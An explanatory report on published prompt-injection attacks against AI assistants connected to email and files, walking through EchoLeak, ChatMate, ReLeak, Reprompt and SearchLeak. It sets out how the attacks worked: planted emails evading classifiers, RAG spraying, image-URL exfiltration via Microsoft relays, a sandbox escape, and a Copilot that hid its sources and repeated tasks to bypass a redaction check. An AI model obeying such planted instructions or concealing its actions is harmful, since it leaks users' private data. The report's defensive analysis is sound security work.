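# Published attacks on AI assistants connected to email, files and tools: how they worked, who is credited, and whether the fixes lasted

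## How a connected assistant can be turned against its user

AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini began as chat programs that answered from their training and what the user typed. Most can now also access a user's accounts. A connected assistant is one that can read a user's private data or act through outside services on the user's behalf. A connector is the link that gives it access to one of those services, such as Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub or a work calendar. With connectors switched on, a user can ask which emails are still unanswered, or have the assistant find a contract and draft a reply to it.

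Outsiders can exploit the same access by putting instructions in text that the assistant will later read. The assistant may carry them out with the user's own permissions. It may copy private mail to a stranger's server, change a calendar or give a false answer. Security researchers have demonstrated this against most of the large assistants since 2023, and such demonstrations have been frequent since 2025. The researchers mostly published after the company had changed its product, so most of the attacks on public record had, according to the companies, stopped working by the time they were published.

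### One stream of text

A language model by itself only continues a text. Ordinary software around it retrieves information and carries out actions. When a user asks a connected assistant which bills are due this week, that software searches the mailbox for messages that look relevant and copies passages from them into one long text, along with the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the question. The model continues that text with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page, read another file or send a message. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can repeat many times for one question.

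The assistant retrieves messages that seem relevant to the user's question, whether they come from a stranger or the user's bank, and nobody has vouched for either. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes.

Vendors, the companies that make or run the assistants, use special markers to tell the model which text comes from them, which from the user and which from a tool. They also train the model to follow the user's instructions and to treat a tool's output only as information. But the markers are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source it attributes a passage to. They trained the classifiers on identical web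 text wrapped in different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text was the user's. A passage's style had more influence than its marker, and simply stating that the user had written the passage also made it more likely to be classified as the user's.

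Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an assistant send out a file, using the same command in 212 different wrappings. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent when it registered most. The four models they probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements may not apply to the larger models inside commercial assistants.

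In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command so that the database cannot run them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent separation because they only ever predict the next token. In this view, prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers that a stranger can persuade it to misuse.

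### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant, who never accesses the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant.

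The technique differs from jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, though people often confuse the two. An attack on a mailbox may not require jailbreaking. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates attacks that defeat a model's refusals from attacks that only use permissions the assistant already has. For example, an assistant that routinely summarises mail and loads pictures can do both for an attacker without breaking any rule it has been given.

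By McHugh's account, his team at the security company Preamble discovered the flaw early in 2022 and published a study of it a few months later, and Willison independently named it prompt injection shortly after that. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described and tested the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could search, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. In one test, a planted email made the assistant forward the same instructions to everyone in the address book. In another, part of the instructions was stored in the assistant's notes. When the researchers reset the assistant and asked it to read its last conversation, it followed the planted instructions again. These tests used prepared content and no real accounts, but the researchers also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, with invisible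 text on a web page open in the browser.

Many attempts fail, and more of them fail now than in 2023. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Willison describes a public challenge of June 2026 in which some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. He also describes a test of July 2026, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in a coding assistant. He would like more independent confirmation, and his caution is justified because low success rates for familiar attacks are a poor guide to how new kinds will perform. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page, it succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. When they added text in the style of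 the model's own reasoning, it succeeded between 56 and 70 per cent of the time.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison wrote in a June 2025 post that an attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, takes in content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

Suppose Maria has an assistant that can read her email, edit her calendar and show pictures in its answers. A stranger sends her an email about garden furniture that includes instructions for any assistant that reads it. The assistant is to show a picture and add the reference number of Maria's train booking to the end of the picture's web address. When Maria asks which emails need an answer today, the assistant reads this one with the rest, finds the reference number and includes the picture in its answer. Her browser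 then requests the picture from the stranger's server, using the address that contains the reference number.

Limiting the assistant to the furniture email removes the private data, so it can pass on only what the stranger wrote and Maria's question. Limiting it to mail Maria wrote herself removes the untrusted content, so the stranger's paragraph never reaches the model. If pictures and every other way to send data out are blocked, the assistant may still look up the reference, but the number stays on Maria's screen.

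The stranger could instead write a paragraph telling the assistant to delete Maria's dentist appointment. This attack works if the assistant reads the stranger's text and can change her calendar. It requires no private data and no way to send data out, so blocking images or hiding the rest of her mail would not stop it. Of the three conditions, the two attacks share only untrusted content, which is the hardest one to remove from a mailbox. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that blocks most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI warns there that planted text can still get in and make an answer wrong, and it does not guarantee that no data will leak.

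A stricter rule also covers actions. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. David C relays this rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, Maria's assistant could not access her calendar while processing a stranger's email, but it would also lose much of the usefulness she connected it for.

In practice, vendors mostly try to stop data from leaving. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025. Almost all the vendors had responded promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. Writing about Lockdown Mode, Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest condition to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. However, planted text still reaches the model after this restriction,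 and the model is still susceptible to it.

### Five stages of an attack

Published attacks differ a good deal in their details, but five stages are enough to set one beside another.

1. Entry. The attacker puts text where the assistant will read it: an email, a shared document, a calendar invitation, a web page, a public comment.
2. Trigger. Something makes the assistant read that text. Often it is the user's own question; it can also be a scheduled task, or a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in.
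3. Data within reach. This is whatever the assistant can read at that moment through its connectors, its memory and the current conversation.
4. Exit or action. The data leaves by some route, or the assistant changes something: it deletes, sends, books, answers falsely.
5. Persistence. Something may outlast the conversation, most often an entry in persistent memory, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations and reads again later. Many attacks have no such stage.

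The entry and the trigger can fail separately. McHugh says that planted text has no effect if no search retrieves it, so attackers write their emails to match the questions they expect users to ask. In Maria's case, the entry is the furniture email and the trigger is her Monday question. The data within reach is her other mail, the exit is the picture, and nothing persists after the attack.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks more finely, into seven stages borrowed from the study of malware: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control (the attacker sends fresh instructions later), lateral movement (the attack spreads to other programs or people) and actions on objective. They applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents and found that at least 21 crossed four or more stages, according to their abstract,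 or at least 15, according to their introduction. They also note that attackers skip and merge stages. Their scheme is useful for judging how far prompt injection has come to resemble malware. The five stages above follow the points at which a vendor can intervene, which makes it easier to see what a fix changed and what it left alone.

### How data gets out

An exfiltration channel is any route by which data the assistant has read can reach the attacker. The most common channels use web addresses, which can carry data as well as identify a page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser requesting a page sends the site the whole address, including anything added to the end, and that sites commonly log the addresses they receive.

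The classic case uses pictures. Assistants format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a short code stands for a picture at a given address. If planted text gets the assistant to include such a code with private data in the address, the browser sends that data to the server when it requests the picture, before the user has read the answer. ChatGPT had this weakness for a long time. Willison (2023) reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had begun to check image addresses before displaying the images.

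An assistant with a browsing tool can also open the address itself, out of the user's sight. An obvious defence is an allow list of web addresses or domains that the assistant may load or contact. OpenAI says this falls short because many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved domain can end at the attacker's. Under a rule OpenAI published in January 2026, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. An address made up to hold Maria's train reference would fail this test, and ChatGPT would then try another site or show a warning. OpenAI promises only that the address itself will not quietly carry user data, and makes no promise about what the page contains.

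An assistant can also leak data through the sequence of links it opens, even when no single address contains a secret. According to Willison, Ayush Paul showed this on Claude in July 2026. Claude's page-fetching tool refused addresses that the model had composed, but it would follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul's site had a page for each letter and asked Claude to spell by following the links one letter at a time. The sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. By 15 July 2026, Anthropic had removed the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had opened.

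Some attacks send stolen data out through trusted services. In January 2026 PromptArmor, which sells security products, reported an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which allowed images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data sent as part of an image request. The attack used this to send the contents of dozens of emails to a form the attacker owned. Willison noted on 12 January 2026 that Superhuman had issued a fix.

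In the last family of attacks, the assistant writes something where the attacker can read it, such as a line in a shared file, a calendar entry that lists the attacker as a guest, a public comment or an ordinary email. These attacks don't involve an odd web address. OpenAI's guidance for companies using Lockdown Mode advises administrators not to enable write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that a malicious outsider can't see the result.

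### Zero-click and one-click

In a zero-click attack, the victim doesn't open or click anything the attacker sent, but often still has to ask the assistant an ordinary question, as Maria did. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also required such a question (Willison, 2025). Its discoverers called it the first zero-click theft of data from that product. In a one-click attack, the victim has to follow one link or open one file.

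The app that displays an assistant's answer can turn an attack that needs a click into a zero-click one. If the answer contains a link with private data in its address, the data normally leaks only when the user clicks the link. But chat programs such as Slack and Telegram fetch a link as soon as it appears in order to show a preview, which sends the same request as a click. Willison (2024) credited the researcher Johann Rehberger with pointing out that apps posting to Slack can switch such previews off. PromptArmor has since found that the open-source assistant OpenClaw, used through Telegram, is exposed by default. The term "zero-click" describes what the victim must do, not how often the attack succeeds.

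### From finder to publication

The finder of a flaw is the person or team that discovers and reports it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the product vendor and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix it. The vendor tries to reproduce the attack, decides whether it counts as a vulnerability under its own rules on credit and scope, and prepares a fix. For a hosted assistant this is usually a server-side fix, which the vendor makes on its own computers, leaving customers nothing to install or inspect. The flaw may receive a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability with a record that can name its finder, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Some vendors also pay the finder a reward, called a bounty. EchoLeak followed this process. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, it was assigned CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft had rolled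 out the fix by 11 June 2025. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty for his report, saying its own staff had already found the flaw. Håkon Måløy made planted instructions copy themselves from one Word document to the next through Copilot. He gave Microsoft 144 days to fix the flaw, but when Willison wrote about the attack on 29 July 2026, no fix covered the whole class of attacks.

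## An email that steers Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant Microsoft sells to organisations alongside its office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches the emails, files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but anyone can send them an email, and Copilot searches those emails too.

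In June 2025 the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack that used a single email to get company data out of Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. In August 2026 the company Rubrik published ChatMate, which starts from a document and gives the attacker a live conversation with the victim's Copilot. In December 2026 Aim Labs, now called Cato AI Labs, published ReLeak, three more attacks that start from an email, like EchoLeak.

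### How EchoLeak's email reached the model

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack chain that Aim Labs built. It began with an email, which could come from any outside address. Before such text reaches Copilot's model, Microsoft runs it through a classifier that tries to detect planted instructions, a threat Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email as a message to its human recipient, with no mention of AI.

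Ravia attributes the weakness of such filters to a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can hide in any topic, tone or language. More examples would presumably help, but office mail is full of legitimate requests, and a sentence asking a colleague to look something up reads the same whether the colleague or Copilot acts on it. Ravia calls detection inherently difficult but doesn't rule it out.

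Once the email gets past the filter, Copilot's search must still retrieve it from the mailbox for the attack to work. Copilot answers questions using passages that its search retrieves, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Aim Labs did not know how Microsoft's search ranks passages, so Ravia reasons from a common design. In that design, an embedding model turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers. Each list marks a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the software retrieves the passages nearest to the question. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b equals a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

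A short email sits at one point, so only a narrow range of questions will retrieve it. An attacker could try to learn what the victim usually asks, but Ravia thinks this would rarely work. His alternative is RAG spraying, which spreads the planted text over as many points as possible so that almost any question lands near one of them. The attacker can send many emails or, as Aim Labs did, one very long email that the search software cuts into chunks, each with its own point.

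The team first considered filling it with slightly garbled copies of the same instructions. A language model can still process text with small random misspellings, while an embedding model may give the garbled copy a very different embedding. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't predict the copies' embeddings. Instead, it repeated the instructions under headings on everyday office subjects, such as onboarding new staff and requesting leave.

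Ravia reports that this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in answer to questions on various topics. He doesn't say how many questions he tried or how often the email was retrieved. Although EchoLeak was zero-click, the employee had to ask Copilot a question close in topic to one of the headings. How often an employee would have done so in a normal week is unknown.

### Out through Microsoft Teams

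The planted text contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive item in its context, the text the model was working from, and put it into a web address. The context held the earlier conversation, the messages and files Copilot had fetched for the question, and some details it loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was less than everything the employee could open, so the potential loss depended on what they had asked about. A question about a redundancy plan, for example, put more sensitive material at risk than one about the holiday calendar.

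Aim Labs first tried to get the data out with a link for the employee to click. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown. Aim Labs wrote the link another way, which gave them a one-click attack.

The same gap existed for pictures, which a browser requests without a click. But Copilot had a second defence, a content security policy with an allow list of the domains from which the browser may load pictures. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser never contacted it. The list had about thirty entries, nearly all of them domains for Microsoft's own services, and the team searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request.

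It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to a site they had never heard of. A service in Teams required no action from the victim. The browser asked Teams for a picture, which its policy allowed, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, using the address that contained the data. In the attack on Superhuman AI that PromptArmor reported seven months later, the data also left through a domain that the product's maker trusted, in that case one of Google's.

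Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which would have shown the employee that it had used a strange email. But the planted text also included an instruction, worded as if for a human reader, never to refer to the email, and Copilot left it out of the sources. EchoLeak stored nothing in Copilot's memory, but the email remained in the mailbox, where a later question could presumably have retrieved it again.

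Ravia of Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used, and the first zero-click flaw in a major AI product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributed the second claim to the researchers. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a theft that people had already shown in a dozen products. He has a point about the picture, which researchers had used against ChatGPT by 2023. Aim Labs' contribution was to get one email past four working defences (the classifier, the link filter, the content security policy and the naming of sources) in a product that large companies rely on. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

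### "LLM scope violation" and proposed remedies

Ravia argues that "indirect prompt injection" is too broad a term to base defences on. He proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the organisation, and the trusted data was everything else in the model's context.

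Ravia draws a comparison with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. Ravia says this narrower name helped them develop a specific protection, a marker value that reveals an overflow when it is corrupted. A defence against scope violations would likewise detect outside text reaching internal data, regardless of the email's wording. This would avoid the classifier's problem, because it would detect a politely worded request as easily as a crude one. Aim Security had built a product based on this idea, and Ravia recommends the product at the end of his account.

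Ravia's definition is hard to apply because legitimate work can follow the same steps as an attack. A supplier emails to ask when a delivery will arrive, the employee tells Copilot to draft a reply, and Copilot looks up the date in an internal file. Here too, a stranger's email has directed the model to internal data. The difference is that the employee wanted this to happen, but people rarely state what they want for each message. The definition therefore depends mostly on explicit consent, which is the part software can least easily check. The same problem affects the stricter rule that David C relays, under which a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger.

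Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, published an academic analysis of Aim Labs' discovery in November 2025. The two authors, at George Washington University, recommend several defences together, on the view that no single layer will hold:

- prompt partitioning, which keeps retrieved text apart from instructions;
- stronger filters on what enters and leaves the model;
- access control based on provenance, so that where a passage came from limits what it can lead to;
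- a strict content security policy.

They also call for continuous testing by people who play the attacker. These remedies act on different parts of the chain. Partitioning works only if the model keeps to the partition, which is doubtful given what Ye and colleagues found about source markers. Access control based on provenance is close to a working form of Ravia's idea, and would sooner or later run into the problem of the supplier's email. A strict content security policy is the easiest to put in place because it doesn't depend on the model. It would have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had left the Teams service off the list, but it covers only what the browser loads.

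### ChatMate: a conversation with the victim's Copilot

EchoLeak's email had to specify in advance what to take, and the attacker got one answer back. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that lets the attacker read an answer and then ask for something else. Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data-security company Rubrik, presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

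The attack uses Copilot's code interpreter. When a user asks for a chart of sales figures, for example, Copilot writes a short Python program, runs it and reads the result. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. This sandbox had no internet connection, and Lahav could not reach other users' sessions from inside it. He describes much of it as well built.

Copilot at first refused to run programs that inspected their environment, but it usually ran them once Lahav disguised them as routine data tasks. On rare occasions it checked the contents first and declined. A mistake in file permissions then gave him administrator rights inside the sandbox, which let him watch its network traffic. He learned from it that the sandbox was an instance of a public Azure product for running untrusted code. Anyone can rent the same environment from Microsoft, so he could then study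 it directly, without going through Copilot.

Lahav escaped the sandbox through a path traversal, a type of bug much older than language models. Suppose a program stores each customer's settings in a folder named after the customer. If it doesn't check the name, someone can enter a path to a different folder instead, and the program will write there. Lahav found a service with this flaw that he could reach from the sandbox. It required no password and ran with full rights on the host, the machine running the sandbox. By combining the bug with a second failure to check input, he could write files of his choosing on the host and eventually run his own code there.

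Azure's separation of customers held, and Lahav found no other customer's sandbox within reach. But the host had an internet connection, which the sandbox lacked. At a briefing in Tokyo in November 2026, reported in Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, he said that sandboxes for AI are in principle the same as older containment systems, and that this one had failed because it exposed more than it needed to.

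At this point Lahav could copy out any document that passed through the sandbox, and for about a week he thought that was the limit. Most of a company's mail and files never pass through it. Then he realised that the connection could also carry text inwards. Copilot reads the output of the programs it runs, so an attacker who controls that output can insert text into the conversation. Following the instructions planted in the document, Copilot treated the output as further instructions and sent its results back to the sandbox. The attacker types a request, which travels through the host and the sandbox into the conversation. Copilot carries it out with the victim's permissions, and the answer returns by the same route. This can continue until the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns.

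Lahav calls this capability remote prompt execution, by analogy with remote code execution, which means running programs on somebody else's machine. He acknowledges that ChatMate closely resembles Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot by the security company Varonis in which later instructions also depended on earlier answers. Reprompt used internet access that Copilot was meant to have, whereas ChatMate had to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet.

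The demonstrated attack uses a Word file that looks like routine business correspondence but contains hidden text. It starts when the victim uploads the file and asks Copilot to fill in some details. This requires more from the victim than a single click, though Lahav says that any other way of planting instructions would work, including Reprompt's one-click route or an email like EchoLeak's. The attacker can reach everything Copilot can open for the victim, including mail, files, calendar and chats. In the demonstration shown in Tokyo, which lasted about 35 seconds, the attacker asked for the text of documents containing passwords and for summaries of personal meetings, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded file.

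Lahav recorded his published demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so he simulated the connection to the attacker's server. He says everything else in it is real. The recording alone therefore does not prove that the whole chain worked over the internet, and the reader has to rely on Lahav's written account for that. Microsoft's response supports his account. The company assigned the escape CVE-2026-32193, with a CVSS score of 8.8, and paid a bounty of $48,000, which Lahav attributes to the flaw's severity.

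He counts five separate faults in the systems beneath Copilot:

- the route to administrator rights in the sandbox;
- the exposure of the host's network;
- the missing password check;
- the path traversal;
- the second failure to check input.

All of them are conventional software faults that engineers know how to fix. They also affected more than Copilot, because the faulty service ran on other Azure products, and a flaw in an unrelated customer application could have given an attacker the same access. Lahav does not list Copilot's tendency to follow hidden text in a document or to treat a program's output as instructions, and he reports no fix for either.

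### ReLeak: three new exits

Simonovich published the later email attacks in *ReLeak* (2026) on 3 December 2026 for Cato AI Labs. Cato AI Labs, which Ravia heads, was formerly Aim Security's research department. According to a Russian press report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), all three attacks develop the idea behind EchoLeak. An email arrives, an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it, without the employee opening anything or approving any extra permission.

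Microsoft's injection classifier failed here as well. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot refused direct commands but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Ravia described the 2025 evasion in much the same way. Antipov writes that Microsoft had since changed its defences, but Copilot could still take instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task. The three attack chains differ after this step.

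One of them (CVE-2026-124115) works like EchoLeak but uses a different relay. Copilot put confidential data into the address of a picture in its answer, the browser requested the picture, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passed the request on to the attacker's server. Varonis had already used Bing this way in SearchLeak, but that attack required the victim to click a link (The Next Web, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*).

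The chain tracked as CVE-2026-124132 needed no browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. The planted instructions made it put a link containing the data into such a file. Microsoft's background services then fetched the link while processing the newly saved file. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Nothing on the screen would have shown this. A content security policy could not have helped, because it restricts only the user's browser and the request came from Microsoft's servers.

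In the remaining chain (CVE-2026-78501), Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server. According to Microsoft's documentation, the code interpreter's sandbox allows no network traffic in or out, so a customer who had read it would have had good reason not to list the interpreter as a possible leak. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two.

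Microsoft had finished fixing the ChatMate escape by mid-April 2026, and Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Within about four months, then, a second team had found a way for code in Copilot's interpreter to reach the internet. Antipov and Punto Informatico do not explain how Cato's code did this, so it may have used a remnant of the earlier weakness or something unrelated. Companies can also use the interpreter in custom assistants they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to those.

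Cato's researchers directed AI agents in the search. The agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and used them to adjust the next attempts. Antipov does not give the number of attempts or a success rate for any of the chains, so it is hard to judge how reliably the attacks worked.

The press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Antipov works from Cato's post, and Punto Informatico names a BleepingComputer report as its source. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) relies on BleepingComputer alone. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so the CVE numbers and Microsoft's three changes to its product are better evidence that the flaws were real.

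### What Microsoft repaired, and what came back

The table gives the public record of each case.

| | EchoLeak | ChatMate | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Aim Labs | Rubrik Zero Labs | Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) |
| CVE and CVSS score | CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 | CVE-2026-32193, 8.8 | CVE-2026-124115 and CVE-2026-124132, no confirmed score; CVE-2026-78501, 8.6 |
| Reported to Microsoft | January 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
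| Fixed by Microsoft | May 2025 | 19 March 2026 (administrator rights in the sandbox); mid-April 2026 (escape to the host) | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 6 August 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None, according to Aim Labs and, as Ravia relays, Microsoft | Lahav does not address it | None known to Cato on 3 December 2026 |

Microsoft issued its advisory on EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, the day the research became public. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Aim Labs had withheld the details until the flaw was fixed. The copy of Ravia's account on Cato's website has an earlier date, 31 May. The three dates for ReLeak are in order of release, and Antipov does not say which chain each belongs to. The fastest ReLeak fix took between 28 and 50 days from Cato's report, and the slowest took between 87 and 109. The EchoLeak fix took about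 four months.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ChatMate on its own servers, where customers could not inspect the changes. Ravia lists several weaknesses in the EchoLeak chain but does not say which ones Microsoft fixed, and fixing any one would have broken the chain. Microsoft could have improved the classifier, made the link filter recognize the other notations, removed the Teams service from the list of approved picture sources, or stopped that service from contacting outside addresses.

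None of ReLeak's three routes for sending data out goes through Teams, which is consistent with the fix to that relay having held, although the published reports mention no retest. In the summer of 2026, however, Copilot could still display an image whose URL it had built from private data, and a browser would still load it through a Microsoft domain that forwarded the request. The list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's domains. Microsoft seems to have fixed the relay that Aim Labs reported but kept the general design, so the next researchers only needed to find another service that fetches URLs for anyone.

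The 2025 and 2026 attacks began in almost the same way. An outsider's email, worded as a reasonable request, passed the classifier, and Copilot acted on it. By 2026 Copilot had also gained new abilities, and Antipov notes that these multiplied the possible ways to get data out. Copilot itself created the files that carried data through OneDrive and SharePoint, and it ran the code that reached the network.

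Microsoft's assurance that EchoLeak affected no customers should carry some weight, even though it comes secondhand through Ravia, because Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and can search their logs. Cato's statement about ReLeak is weaker because it means only that the company had heard of no affected customers or real attacks by the day it published. As an outside company, Cato could not see what passed through Microsoft's servers before the repairs in September and November.

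## Links that carry a hidden request: Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and RovoBlast

EchoLeak worked only if its email got past a filter and an employee then asked Copilot a question that retrieved it. An attacker can avoid both requirements by sending the victim a link to the assistant's own website with a request written into the address. When the victim follows the link, the assistant carries out the request as if the victim had typed it. In 2026 the data-security company Varonis published three attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot, called Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. It published a fourth, RovoBlast, on an assistant made by the software company Atlassian.

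### A request inside a web address

When someone searches an online shop, the words they typed often appear in the address of the results page, in a labelled slot called a parameter. Makers of AI assistants adopted the same convention so that a link could open the assistant with a question already in the box. Some assistants also ran the question immediately. Varonis calls misuse of the parameter "parameter-to-prompt injection". Its *Reprompt* (2026) mentions earlier research on this parameter by Tenable for ChatGPT and LayerX for Perplexity.

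Vendors train models to treat text from a document only as information, but a request hidden in a link enters the conversation as the user's own message, so a model that follows its training perfectly will still carry it out. A classifier that screens incoming mail and files has nothing to check. The attacker also doesn't have to guess what the victim will ask, because the click both delivers the request and makes the assistant read it.

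All four attacks need one click from the victim. The victim has little reason to be suspicious because the link's address belongs to Microsoft or Atlassian, and filters that look for fake login pages tend to let it through. Most victims are already signed in, so the request runs with their permissions and without a password. Vendors can fix this in an ordinary way, by having the site put the request in the text box and wait for the user to press Enter. This fix doesn't depend on how the model would respond to the request, and vendors have no equivalent for planted text.

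### Reprompt: asking the consumer Copilot twice

Reprompt attacked Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant that Red Hot Cyber describes as built into Windows and Edge. The attack needed no connectors because Copilot already had the user's name, location and past conversations. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* also lists the history of files the user had opened.

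The Varonis researchers wanted Copilot to fetch an address on their server, with the data included in the address itself. Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually opened an address only when given a reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before sending the request. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the task as a puzzle that Copilot could solve only by opening the address.

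The check for sensitive data covered only the first attempt. When the researchers told Copilot to do every task twice and compare the results, it removed a secret test phrase from the address the first time but sent it intact the second time. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check for speed.

At this stage a link could take only one item, and anyone who read the link could see which one. The researchers removed both limits by having their server reply to each fetch with the next instruction. In the published example, Copilot sent the user's name, then the time, the location, everything it had learned about the user and a summary of the last conversation. An attacker could base each request on the previous answer, much as in the later ChatMate attack. Inspecting the link with software on the victim's computer would reveal only the start of the exchange. Ars Technica's *A single click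 mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026. Varonis said that Reprompt itself did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later it showed the same kind of link working in that product.

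### SearchLeak: a picture requested too early

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Enterprise Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a page for searching an organisation's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft meant the parameter in the page's URL for search terms, but Copilot also followed instructions placed there. Taler, a researcher at Varonis, says the team was surprised this worked in a product that was supposed to have extra safeguards.

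Copilot could search everything the employee had access to, including the mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. The published demonstration takes the title of one email, which can be valuable because some services put a login code in the subject line, as in Taler's example. His wider list, which includes salary data and acquisition plans, is based on what Copilot had permission to access, not on a theft he demonstrates.

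The assistant in Enterprise Search could not reach the internet itself, so Taler used the victim's browser. The request in the link told Copilot to find the email and include in its answer a picture whose address contained the email's title. Microsoft had anticipated dangerous code in answers, so it wrapped each answer to make the browser display any code as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot shows an answer while still writing it, and Microsoft applied the wrapping only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had read the picture code and requested the picture from that address. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

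The page's content security policy still limited where pictures could come from, so Taler needed an approved Microsoft service to relay the request, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. He used Bing's image search, which takes a picture's address and downloads the picture for analysis. Making someone else's server send a request in this way is called server-side request forgery.

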